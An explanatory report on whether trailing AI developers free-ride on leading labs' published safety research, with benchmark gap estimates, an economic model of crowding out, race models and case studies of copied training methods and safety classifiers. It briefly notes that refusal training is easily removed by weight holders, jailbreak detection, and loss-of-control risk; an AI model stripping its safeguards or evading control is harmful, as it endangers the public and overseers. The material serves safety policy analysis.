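# Trailing AI developers and the safety research that leading labs publish

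## Leading and trailing developers, and the claim about them

The companies that build the most capable AI models also publish research on how to make such models safe. The published work includes papers, tests, datasets, code, small models that filter dangerous requests, and written policies on when a model is too risky to release. It is roughly what economists call a public good, because other developers can use it without paying and one developer's use leaves just as much for the next. Some companies with weaker models appear to do little safety work of their own, and it is natural to suspect that this is because they can use the leading companies' work for free. Economists would call that free-riding, which means benefiting from a good while contributing less to it than one otherwise would.

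### Who leads and who trails

A leader is a developer whose best model is the most capable in the world or close to it. A follower is a developer whose best model trails the leaders' by months or more.

The leading AI developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the frontier as largely a contest among the three, and test scores support this. In late October 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) published a new version of its index, which weights knowledge work, coding, science and general tasks equally. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 58 points and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second with 57. The two companies held the top five places, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50. Google looks closer on another composite, the research group Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index. Mantell and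 Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Opus 5.5 and Astra both score 169 on it and Gemini scores 166.

Trailing developers are more numerous, and most of the prominent ones are Chinese. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund and became famous in January 2025 with R1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) was spun out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models. One of its lead investors is Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, whose own lab makes the Qwen models. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, noted in 2025 that Alibaba releases Qwen in sizes to suit users ranging from academics to small businesses. Mistral AI, another trailing developer, is based in France. Gul counts dozens more Chinese developers, including the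 food-delivery company Meituan, which entered the field in June 2026.

Many followers release open weights, meaning they put the model's parameters online for anyone to download, run and modify. The leaders mostly keep their weights private and sell access, so much of the evidence on the gap compares open models with closed ones. That is only roughly the same as comparing followers with leaders. For example, Alibaba keeps some of its models closed, and OpenAI has released an open one.

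### The size of the gap

Evaluators usually state the gap in months, meaning the age of the leading model that a follower's new model can match. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the closed frontier on average since January. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested a single model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on nine benchmarks and judged it about eight months behind.

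CAISI's method borrows from the statistics of school exams, treating models as students and benchmark tasks as questions. The chance that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. CAISI estimates every θ and δ together from the results, then looks for the American model that the new one matches in ability. DeepSeek's V4 Pro matched GPT-5, which was then eight months old. In DeepSeek's own published results, V4 Pro matched rival models that were only two months old.

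Much of that disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, V4 Pro solved 74% against 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI has kept private, the scores were 44% and 78%. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, shows the same pattern, with open models lagging by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. When Artificial Analysis moved most of its index to private material, the gap between the top model and the best open-weight one grew from 3 points to 12. That 12-point gap counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, although Moonshot had not yet released its weights. The best models that people could actually download, from DeepSeek and Z.ai, scored 32 against the leader's 58, according to 杨 (2026), in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*. A likely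 explanation for the wider gap on private tests is that developers tune their models, deliberately or not, towards tests they can see.

Hacking ability has had the closest scrutiny, because governments worry about it. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that leading open-weight models lagged the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Mantell and Stewart cite an estimate of six to seven months by October, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the strongest open model.

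Moonshot can match the leading developers at some things, but test results for its Kimi K3 model suggest that it is still a follower. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026 and beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in a ranking of front-end coding, which Axios reported under the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported the first official test results. On a simulated 32-step attack against a company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5.

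The comparable figures for Alibaba and Mistral are older. On Epoch AI's index, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max (September 2025) scored just below a model OpenAI had released five months earlier. Mistral Medium 3 (May 2025) scored about the same as an Anthropic model from October 2024. A lag of four to eight months is a reasonable working estimate for the strongest trailing developers in 2026, and the longer end is more believable where the tests are private. Smaller developers may be much further behind.

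### How knowledge reaches followers

A developer six months behind the leaders has had six months to find out how they built their models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how much this helps companies that are short of computing power. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as Z.ai and MiniMax, two trailing Chinese developers, combined.

Knowledge spreads between AI developers when researchers at rival companies gossip or change employers, as some did in moving from OpenAI to Mistral. Engineers also read what a leader has made public and work out the missing parts. A small group of academics nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although public information about it was limited. Simply knowing that something is possible can also help a good deal. After OpenAI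 released o1, the first reasoning model, several other labs produced their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the computation used for o1, though the figure for o1 is speculative.

Followers can learn from the leaders' models as well as from their staff and papers. In distillation, a developer collects many answers from a stronger model and trains its own model on them. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Distillation takes little data by the standards of the field. About 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and MiniMax may have gathered 100 billion from Claude. If a developer has released its model's weights, others can build on the model directly. Many Chinese labs started out that way with Meta's Llama, as Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) recounts.

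Epoch AI doubts that all this together makes up for a tenfold shortage of compute, though it admits that the evidence is thin. Distillation might shrink the gap several-fold, and copying methods probably does less. A follower that understood a leader's new method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and in practice it must first run experiments to find out which of its guesses about the method are right. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they probably wouldn't do if they could look up the answers. Knowledge also flows from followers to leaders. DeepSeek, for example, devised and published GRPO, a widely known algorithm for training reasoning models.

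Epoch AI is writing about capabilities, and developers often keep capability methods secret. Published safety research can spread by the same routes more easily, because a trailing developer can read the method instead of reconstructing it. That developer still needs staff who understand the research and can make it work on a different model. Economists call this in-house skill absorptive capacity.

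### What safety research covers

Safety research is work to keep AI models from doing harm, whether because someone misuses them or because they behave in ways their developers did not intend. Some of it concerns training, such as teaching a model to refuse to help with a cyberattack. Some concerns guardrails, the filters and monitors a developer puts around a model it serves to the public. Researchers also test models for dangerous abilities and study the computations inside a model to learn why it answers as it does. Many would also include drafting risk policies, the written rules by which a developer decides what to test for and when to hold a model back.

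For the question of borrowing, these subjects matter less than how much of the work a second developer can skip.

A trailing developer can skip a piece of safety research entirely when the result is knowledge that only has to be produced once. For example, AISI states that anyone who holds a model's weights can often easily undo its refusal training. Once researchers have established that, no other developer has to pay to discover it.

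The second developer doesn't have to build **reusable tools**, but it does have to run them itself. CAISI ran part of its examination of DeepSeek V4 Pro with a ready-made component of Inspect, a free testing program from AISI. The two institutes tested Kimi K3 with ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University. Each task is built on a real flaw in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser.

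Developers must also **repeat some work for each model**. Before the simulated network attack that stopped Kimi K3 at step 17, AISI had run the same exercise on Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which averaged 11 steps. That score did not predict how Kimi K3 would do, so the testers had to run the exercise again. They ran it ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Kimi K3 completed the entire attack once. The computing cost can be modest: AISI puts a full-length run at roughly $85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, excluding salaries. But the cost recurs with each new model, as do the costs of training it to refuse, fitting filters to it, and watching for misuse after its public release.

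A single project may involve all three. Suppose a leader finds a better way to teach refusals and releases a dataset for it. The finding is knowledge and the dataset is a tool, but every developer that wants the benefit must still train its own model on the data and check the result.

### The claim in four parts

The complaint that followers live off the leaders' safety research runs together four statements:

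1. Followers invest little in safety.
2. Followers use the safety research that leaders publish.
3. Followers invest little *because* they can use that research.
4. Leaders should therefore publish less of it.

These need different kinds of evidence. Outsiders can measure how much followers invest by counting money, staff, tests run and results disclosed, as far as that information is available. Technical reports and code contain evidence of followers' use of published work. The causal statement is harder to test because it concerns what followers would have done if the leaders had published nothing, which nobody can observe. The recommendation to publish less depends both on facts and on how one weighs a safer model today against more safety research later.

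Each statement can be true while the next one is false. A follower might invest little in safety and also ignore the published research. Another might borrow heavily from that research but invest little for an unrelated reason. For example, it might have a tenth of a leader's compute and use all of it to catch up, or its customers and government might not ask about safety. If the papers disappeared, this second follower's safety budget would stay the same. It might even fall if a published test had alerted the company to a problem.

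Even if free research does lead followers to cut their own safety efforts, it would not follow that leaders should publish less. A follower that copies a good method may well end up with a safer model than it would have built with a larger safety budget and only its own ideas. The people who use that model, or are affected by what others do with it, have more reason to care about how safe it is than about who paid for the research.

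## Free-riding on safety research: the economic model

In economic theory, a follower that can read the leaders' safety research for free might do either less or more safety work of its own. Simple algebra shows which factors determine the outcome. The theory starts from the idea of a public good.

### What kind of good published research is

In 1954 Paul Samuelson gave the modern definition of public goods as those for which one person's consumption "leads to no subtractions from any other individual's consumption of that good", a passage reprinted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*. Economists now call this property non-rivalry. A few years later Richard Musgrave proposed another test, based on whether a good is excludable, meaning that someone can keep other people from using it. Economists today usually reserve "public good" for things that are both non-rivalrous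 and non-excludable, such as national defence. Rice is rivalrous and excludable. A film in a cinema is non-rivalrous, but the cinema can turn people away at the door, and economists call such things club goods.

A published safety paper meets both tests for a public good. DeepSeek can read it without leaving any less for Mistral, and the leading lab that published it can't stop either company from reading it. But some of what a developer needs to act on the paper is not a public good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the idea of a steam engine is a public good, while each actual engine is a private one. By the same reasoning, a published method for testing a model is a public good, but the work of running the test on each new model is not.

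When a leading developer keeps a finding secret, the finding becomes excludable. It is still non-rivalrous, since a second developer could use it without limiting the leader's own use. If the leader shares it with a few chosen partners, it is a club good. The exclusion is imperfect, but it can last for months.

Public goods are hard to fund because people can benefit from them without paying. In the encyclopedia's example, Bob and Sally would each value a radio station at 100, and the station costs 150. If they split the cost, each gains 25. If Bob pays alone, he loses 50 and Sally gains 100. Bob is better off not paying whatever Sally does, and the same is true for her, so the station isn't built. Unlike the radio station, much of the safety research already exists. Leaders have published it without waiting for followers to contribute, so a follower only has to decide how much to add.

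### Safe deployment is a different good

The public needs the models in circulation to do no harm, and has little direct use for safety research itself. Safe deployment in this sense is also a public good, since everyone benefits from it and nobody can be excluded. But developers' contributions to it combine differently from their contributions to research.

Economists used to assume that the amount of a public good was the sum of individual contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two alternatives. Under a weakest-link rule, the community gets only the smallest contribution, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. Under a best-shot rule, it gets the largest, as when many people pursue a single prize and one success is enough for all. He showed that people underprovide a weakest-link good less severely than an ordinary public good,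 and a best-shot good more severely. The intuition is that nobody can make up for your broken link, whereas somebody else's success makes your attempt pointless. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had people play all three versions in turn-taking experiments, and the results strongly confirmed the theory. They also noted that people generally free-ride far less than the standard theory predicts.

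AI safety discoveries look like best-shot goods, because everyone can benefit from what one lab finds. Free-riding on them should therefore be common, and it is mostly harmless, since repeating the work would waste money.

Safe deployment is closer to the weakest-link case. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack will look for a model that will help. If three developers have safety levels of 9, 9 and 0, the attacker will use the third developer's model, and the other two developers' precautions won't prevent the attack. The fit is imperfect because the least guarded model may not be capable enough for the attacker, and because other harms, such as bad medical advice from chatbots, add up across developers.

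Hirshleifer's more optimistic result also depends on the parties caring about the outcome to roughly the same degree. A developer that gains little from safety will stop investing in it early, and extra effort by the others does not raise the minimum. They would do better to strengthen the weakest link, for instance by giving that developer research it would not have funded.

### When published research replaces the follower's own

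To see what such a gift does, suppose a follower chooses an amount of safety effort x, which costs c per unit. The leaders have published a stock of research s, and the follower can use a fraction β of it. If a unit of borrowed research does the same job as a unit of the follower's own, the follower's safety level is x + βs. Let the benefit it gets from that level be

b ln(1 + x + βs).

The logarithm makes each extra unit of safety worth less than the one before. The number b measures how much the developer itself gains from safety, whether through sales, fewer lawsuits, easier relations with regulators or the values of its staff.

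One more unit of effort brings in b/(1 + x + βs) and costs c. The follower keeps going until the two are equal, which gives

x = b/c − 1 − βs,

or zero if that comes out negative.

An eager follower with b = 10 and c = 1 chooses 9 units of effort if the leaders publish nothing, and 5 if they publish research worth 4 units to it. Its safety level is 9 in both cases, so the published research has made its model no safer. Economists call this crowding out, and here it is complete because every borrowed unit replaces one that the follower would have produced. Critics of followers object that the research instead saves the company costs, here 4 units, which it can spend on making its model more capable.

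A reluctant follower with b = 0.5 makes no effort with or without the published research, because even the first unit would cost 1 and bring in at most 0.5. Publication therefore raises its safety level from 0 to 4 without displacing any of its own effort. In the example with levels of 9, 9 and 0, the weakest link would rise to 4.

In general, the follower ends up with the larger of b/c − 1, which it would have built alone, and βs, the free stock. In this version of the economic model, publication never makes the follower's AI less safe, and makes it safer whenever βs exceeds b/c − 1.

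A moderate follower, with b = 5, makes the theory hard to test. Without publication it would put in 4 units of effort. With publication it puts in none and relies entirely on borrowed research, so its safety level is still 4. The reluctant follower also puts in no effort and has a safety level of 4, so an outside observer can't tell the two apart. But if the leaders stopped publishing, the moderate follower would put in 4 units itself, while the reluctant follower's safety level would drop to zero. Finding that a company borrows a great deal and spends almost nothing therefore doesn't show whether the borrowing caused the low spending.

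### When published research makes the follower's work more productive

A lot of published research can't replace effort, because it is useless without some. A set of test questions protects nobody until a developer runs it and acts on the results. Economists call two things complements when having one makes the other more valuable. To represent this, let the benefit be

b ln(1 + x(1 + βs)).

Each unit of effort now counts 1 + βs times, and a follower that makes no effort gets no safety however much the leaders publish. Setting the gain from another unit equal to its cost gives

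x = b/c − 1/(1 + βs),

again with a floor of zero. With the same published stock of 4, the eager follower raises its effort from 9 to 9.8. The reluctant follower, which used to do nothing, now puts in 0.3. Economists call this crowding in.

The table gives the results for all three followers, before and after publication, with c = 1 and βs = 4.

| Follower | Published research | Own effort | Safety level |
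|---|---|---|---|
| Eager (b = 10) | replaces effort | 9 → 5 | 9 → 9 |
| Moderate (b = 5) | replaces effort | 4 → 0 | 4 → 4 |
| Reluctant (b = 0.5) | replaces effort | 0 → 0 | 0 → 4 |
| Eager (b = 10) | multiplies effort | 9 → 9.8 | 9 → 49 |
| Moderate (b = 5) | multiplies effort | 4 → 4.8 | 4 → 24 |
| Reluctant (b = 0.5) | multiplies effort | 0 → 0.3 | 0 → 1.5 |

The reluctant follower reaches a higher safety level with research that replaces effort (4) than with research that multiplies it (1.5). A developer that cares even less, with b = 0.1, would ignore research that multiplies effort, because five times 0.1 is still less than the cost of the first unit of effort. A leader that wanted to make the least willing developers safer would do best to give them something close to a finished product, but this kind of research is also the most likely to displace effort by other developers.

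The increase from 9 to 9.8 isn't robust, because it depends on the benefit being logarithmic. Better tools make each hour of work more valuable, but they also let a developer reach an acceptable level sooner and stop. If the benefit is instead b(1 − e^(−x(1 + βs))), which levels off quickly, the eager follower cuts its effort from 2.3 to 0.8 when the leaders publish, although its safety level still rises from 2.3 to 3.9. The reluctant follower raises its effort from zero to about 0.2, much as before. So research that multiplies the value of safety work may raise or lower the effort of a company that already does such work, but can only raise the effort of a company that does none.

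### The skill to use what others publish

The model so far treats β as outside the follower's control. In practice a follower has some control over it, because it can build up its absorptive capacity, the in-house skill needed to understand and use other firms' discoveries. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, argued that firms do research partly so that they can learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories. If so, spillovers, meaning benefits of one firm's research that reach others without payment, reduce a firm's need to make its own discoveries but increase the reward for having people who can understand those of other firms. Cohen and Levinthal showed that spillovers may therefore increase the total amount of research an industry does, whereas economists had traditionally expected them to discourage it, and reported regressions in support of their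 account. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, made the term familiar.

Suppose again that published research replaces a follower's own effort, but that a follower can use it only if it has a safety team of some minimum size. If the minimum is 0.5 units, the reluctant follower will pay for exactly that much, because the team costs 0.5 and brings a benefit of about 0.85. Free research has then led a company that did nothing to hire its first safety staff, and its safety level rises from 0 to 4.5. If the minimum is 1 unit, the benefit is about 0.9, which doesn't cover the cost, so the company hires nobody and can't use the leaders' research.

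The same requirement also limits crowding out for the eager follower, which would otherwise cut its effort from 9 to 5. If it takes a team of 7 to use the published work, the follower will cut only to 7.

The minimum skill needed to use published AI safety research surely varies with the material. Downloading a ready-made filter takes less skill than adapting a training method devised for a different model. A company can't free-ride on work it is unable to use, so this variation matters for the complaint about followers.

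### What the model leaves out

The model takes b as given, but developers probably differ most in b. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives several reasons to expect b to be too low for all of them. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex AI system is, so they won't pay the right premium for a safer one. Some harms fall on people who never bought the product, and these cost the developer nothing unless courts or regulators intervene. A developer that responds only to its own b will therefore choose less safety than society would want, even if nobody has published any safety research.

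Publication can also change b. Once a leader releases a test for some danger, customers and officials can ask every other developer for its score. Suppose these requests raise the reluctant follower's b from 0.5 to 6. With a free stock of 4 that replaces its own effort, the formula gives 6 − 1 − 4 = 1 unit of effort, up from zero. Publication has then increased the follower's effort, even though the published research is a direct substitute for its own.

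*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes how developers can also free-ride on a shared reputation. If customers and voters judge the AI industry as a whole, a careless company benefits from the trust that careful ones have earned, and a disaster at one company hurts all of them. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear plant operators saw that they shared a reputation in this way and set up an institute to inspect one another. A follower that relies on the leaders' reputation would continue to do so even if they stopped publishing safety research, and an observer could easily mistake this for free-riding on the research itself.

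The model also omits time and competition. It has a single follower that makes a single choice, while real developers replace their AI models every few months and race one another. Free research may even make that race less intense. Askell and colleagues observe that companies entering a market late can free-ride on the front-runner's research and development, which is one reason being first is sometimes worth little. When it is worth little, companies have less reason to cut corners on safety to get there first.

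### Why the producer does too little

The model also treats the leaders' stock of research as given, although someone had to decide to fund it. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, identifies two features of safety research that discourage developers from producing it: its benefits spill over to rivals, and much of its cost is a fixed sum that developers must pay up front, regardless of how many customers they later serve.

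Suppose a new method costs 10 to develop and would be worth 4 to each of five developers that share a market. The work is worth doing because together they would gain 20, but no single developer will spend 10 to gain 4. A company that served the whole market would gain all 20, so it would pay for the work. Competition therefore reduces the incentive to do such research even without spillovers, because each competitor has fewer sales over which to spread the fixed cost. Spillovers reduce the incentive further, since a developer that pays for the research also gives each rival a benefit worth 4.

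Trout doesn't think free-riding affects all safety research equally. Much of this research consists of small improvements to established techniques, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce higher-rated ones. Developers have refined that technique extensively because their products depend on it. He is more worried about exploratory work, such as finding ways to build systems that are safe by design or learning how to control a useful but untrusted model, because it requires scientific breakthroughs, which spread easily.

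Competition can, however, encourage spending on safety, because a safer product can win customers from rivals. Economists have found that firms may even spend too much on safety for this reason when their products are close substitutes. But this incentive applies to failures that customers notice, such as an assistant inventing facts, and is much weaker for rare disasters whose victims are mostly bystanders. Trout expects the shortfall to be greatest for such disasters, and he cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts said that safety research should get more or much more priority.

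His argument that developers underinvest in safety research has more support from theory than from evidence. The survey records opinions, and the closest empirical work he cites, on whether firms in concentrated industries spend more on controlling pollution, has contradictory results. Of the several ways to share the cost of research, he favours an insurance requirement that would pool it.

The problem does not depend on followers behaving badly. A follower could use every published method without cutting its own safety budget, and the leader would still not be paid for the research. A leader could capture more of the value by keeping its research secret, but then the other four developers in the example would lose 4 each.

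### Two models of the race

Two papers from the autumn of 2026 add competition over speed. They make opposite assumptions about how safety knowledge moves between companies, and neither lets a company choose how much safety research to do.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories progressing from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each divides its computing power between capability research, customers and safety, with the safety share fixed at 5%. Each laboratory builds up its own safety knowledge S, which multiplies the danger by e^(−S), so a year's work at the normal rate cuts all later danger to about 36% of what it would have been. None of this knowledge spills over to the other laboratories, which means β is zero in the terms of the simple model.

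The laboratories race because arriving early improves their chance of winning a commercial prize, and each counts only its own share of the danger that its speed creates. In Gan's main scenario, the transition takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rule setting a common research pace would lengthen the transition to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 6%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario as illustrative targets, so the comparison between regimes is more informative than the percentages.

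Gan then asks what would happen if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately. They would all work from the same frontier, so nobody could get ahead and the contest would disappear. Each would also bear the full danger of any further progress it made, because its research would advance everyone's models. They would therefore slow down to the pace of the common rule. This result requires publication to be complete and immediate, and it leaves out foreign rivals, a serious omission because most of the prominent followers are Chinese. It also applies only to capability research. Gan notes that publishing safety findings would have different effects, but doesn't model them.

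In another calculation, Gan raises the amount of safety knowledge that a laboratory gains from each month of work, which is roughly the effect that access to other people's results should have. With 25% more knowledge per month, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if the laboratories didn't speed up. But because progress has become less dangerous, they raise the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 61%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 66%. Across the larger improvements that Gan tries, the faster race cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk.

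Most of the benefit survives, but greater speed offsets some of it. This kind of crowding out would not show up in safety budgets, because every laboratory in the model continues to spend exactly 5% on safety.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each choose how fast to advance, at a speed from 0 to 1. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only when the more capable firm is above the threshold. Both firms face the same threshold, and neither pays for it. In the model, safety knowledge is fully shared and comes from outside the industry, so neither firm has any safety effort to cut.

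The model does show the value of faster safety progress. Let p be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and q the rate at which its profit shrinks as its rival's capability grows. In the simplest version, disaster occurs at a constant rate whenever the leading firm is above the threshold. If that rate is below (1 − g)(p − q), the firms cannot sustain restraint and they race. If it is above (1 − g)p, permanent racing is not an equilibrium, because a firm would gain by slowing down even if its rival never did. Between those two values, the firms may either race or show restraint.

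With p = 2, q = 1 and a disaster rate of 0.3, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 when safety advances at half the maximum speed, and the firms race. At nine-tenths of the maximum, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium because keeping pace with safety means giving up very little growth. If published research speeds up safety progress for everyone, it can therefore make restraint easier to sustain, whereas in Gan's model more productive safety work leads to a faster race. The difference arises partly because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch and respond to each other, while Gan's laboratories each commit to a single research share. Fudenberg and Koh also find that if the risk grows in proportion to how far the leading firm has overshot the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety progress is almost as fast as the race.

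The papers also differ on how much a trailing developer matters. In Gan's model, every laboratory adds its own share of the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's, all of the danger comes from the most capable firm, so a follower is harmless until it takes the lead, and in the cooperative equilibrium the leader may pause while the follower races to catch up. That assumption suits dangers that only the most advanced systems pose, such as the loss of human control over them, but not misuse, because a model several months behind the frontier may already be capable enough to cause harm. The weakest-link rule describes misuse better.

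## Training methods and filters that trailing developers copy

The best evidence of what followers take from the leaders' research is in the followers' own technical reports. A developer that explains how it applied a published method has documented its use. A citation alone shows only that the staff knew of the method or compared their work with it. A resemblance between two systems is even weaker evidence, because teams with the same problem often arrive at similar solutions.

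### Training on feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback has three steps. The developer first trains a model on examples of good answers. The model then writes pairs of answers to the same questions, people pick the better one in each pair, and the developer uses their choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives any answer a score r. The standard version assumes that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

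σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is the logistic function that also appears in CAISI's ability scores. An answer that scores one point higher should win 73% of the time. Finally, the developer adjusts the original model so that it produces higher-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for drifting far from where it began. If people consistently prefer a refusal to instructions for making a bomb, the model learns to refuse.

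Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version of reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017, and in 2022 OpenAI described how it had used the method to make language models follow instructions. A trailing developer can copy the published method for free but has to pay for the human judgements used in training.

Anthropic published constitutional AI in 2022 as a way to replace many human judgements with a model's. The developer writes a list of principles, the "constitution". The model answers a provocative question, criticises its answer using one of the principles and rewrites it, and the developer trains the model on the rewritten answers. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the main difference from the older method is that an AI then applies the principles to pick the better answer in each pair, and its choices train the reward model.

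A trailing developer that adopts constitutional AI can avoid buying tens of thousands of human labels, but it must still choose the principles and have a model good enough to apply them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* reports that models trained on AI feedback are more harmless than those trained on human feedback alone. The method is standard enough that *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of that field, describes it when explaining how language models can supply feedback.

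Software can check many answers in mathematics and coding, but not in more general tasks. For these, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that DeepSeek uses "the constitutional AI approach", citing Anthropic's paper, with V3's own votes as the source of feedback. DeepSeek reports that the method greatly improved results in subjective evaluations and that adding further constitutional inputs can steer the model.

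The passage doesn't list DeepSeek's principles or mention refusals or harm. DeepSeek seems to have valued the method largely as a cheap source of feedback on general quality. A trailing developer can therefore adopt a safety technique without getting much safety from it. Outsiders also can't work out how much money DeepSeek saved. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, which scores the company on what it discloses, found no information about where it gets new human-made training data or what instructions it gives the people who produce it.

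DeepSeek's account of R1 contains even less about safety in supervised training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) sorts about 805,000 training examples into mathematics, code, science and engineering, logic, and a general category. Mathematics and code make up 75% of them, and safety has no category of its own. R1 may still have had safety training, because DeepSeek reused part of V3's data, which may include refusals, and the count leaves out reinforcement learning.

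### A recipe followed closely

Reflection, an American start-up, describes what it borrowed in much more detail. It released its first open-weight model, Beam, in November 2026 and describes it as competitive with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which makes Reflection a trailing developer. The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Beam's safety training follows deliberative alignment, a method OpenAI published in 2024.

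*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) explains that deliberative alignment trains a model to recall the relevant safety rules and reason about them without having them in the prompt. Strong reasoning models answer more safely when they are given the rules, but including every rule in every request is slow, and the model may miss the one that matters.

Reflection gave a model its safety policy and a request, and had the model write several answers with the reasoning behind each. A second model threw out answers that helped with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. Another model rewrote the remaining reasoning to read as general thinking about safety, without reciting the policy. Reflection then trained on these examples with the policy removed, so that the model had to supply the principles itself.

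Reflection didn't have to invent this procedure, because OpenAI's paper described it, but it still had to carry it out. It wrote its own policy, trained a model, looked for prompts that made the model misbehave or refuse too much, added the ones it found to the training data, and repeated the process. For the reinforcement learning that followed, it bought human-written attacks from vendors and used synthetic ones from the security company Gray Swan. It also built a judge that receives different information for different tasks. When an attacker hides a request in code, for example, the judge also receives the original request.

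Safety accounted for only 1.6% of the supervised examples and 5% of the reinforcement learning mixture for the model that Reflection trained specially for safety and alignment. These shares are a poor measure of the cost, because the expensive part may be finding the right examples.

Reflection also had to test how the method would behave on its own model, which it could not learn from OpenAI's paper. In early experiments, it kept the data and recipe fixed and increased the size of the safety model from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters. Unnecessary refusals fell by almost half, while performance on harmful requests got about 3% worse. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) noted more generally in January that deliberative alignment worked for OpenAI's powerful models but that researchers had hardly studied it on weaker open ones.

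In the economic model, deliberative alignment multiplies a developer's safety effort, so it doesn't help a developer that has no policy, no judge and no attacks to train against. A developer that already does safety training can add it fairly easily, because the method mainly produces ordinary training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique when it is simple to implement and causes little loss of capability. This is plausible, and it would help explain why methods of this kind spread, but the paper offers it as advice to researchers and doesn't measure adoption.

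### Ready-made filters

A safety classifier is a model, usually a small one, that flags harmful messages. A developer can run it on users' requests, the main model's answers, or both, and block what it flags. Several companies have released classifiers that anyone can download. In *Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) compare many of them with one they built at Mistral. The table is based on their comparison.

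| Classifier | Released by | Reads | Returns | Can the user set the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | Text and images | Label | No |
| ShieldGemma | Google | Text | Score | Yes |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | Text | Reasoning and label | Yes |
| WildGuard | Allen Institute for AI | Text | Label | No |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | Text | Label | No |
| Shieldstral | Mistral | Text and images | Score | Yes |

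A configurable policy is useful because developers disagree about what to block. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) gives the example of content that is fine in a cybersecurity research tool but harmful on a mental-health platform. A classifier with fixed categories labels that content the same way on both.

A developer that downloads a classifier avoids collecting labelled examples and training on them. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark that includes a survey of these classifiers, lists 1.19 million training examples for Qwen3Guard. The developer must still decide how cautious to be, check that the classifier works in its users' languages, and pay to run it on every message. The running cost varies a good deal with how much text the classifier generates. The OpenAI classifier writes out its reasoning before each verdict, while Shieldstral needs to produce only one word.

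Researchers report using these tools in their experiments. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a study of how to train models to refuse particular kinds of request, used WildGuard to check about 47,000 training responses and Llama Guard 3 to measure how often the resulting models produced unsafe content. Without the classifiers, people would have had to read the responses. This is good evidence that the tools save labour, but it doesn't show that trailing developers use them in their products. Mistral and DeepSeek both describe filters of their own.

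In November 2024, Mistral began selling access to a classifier it had already used to moderate its chatbot, Le Chat (Mistral, 2024). That version sorted text into nine categories. The current version, released in March 2026 and offered free, handles much longer conversations and also detects jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into answering requests it would otherwise refuse (Mistral, 2026). According to Mistral's *Moderate Inputs/Outputs*, customers can submit plain text or a conversation, and for plain text the service returns a score for each category.

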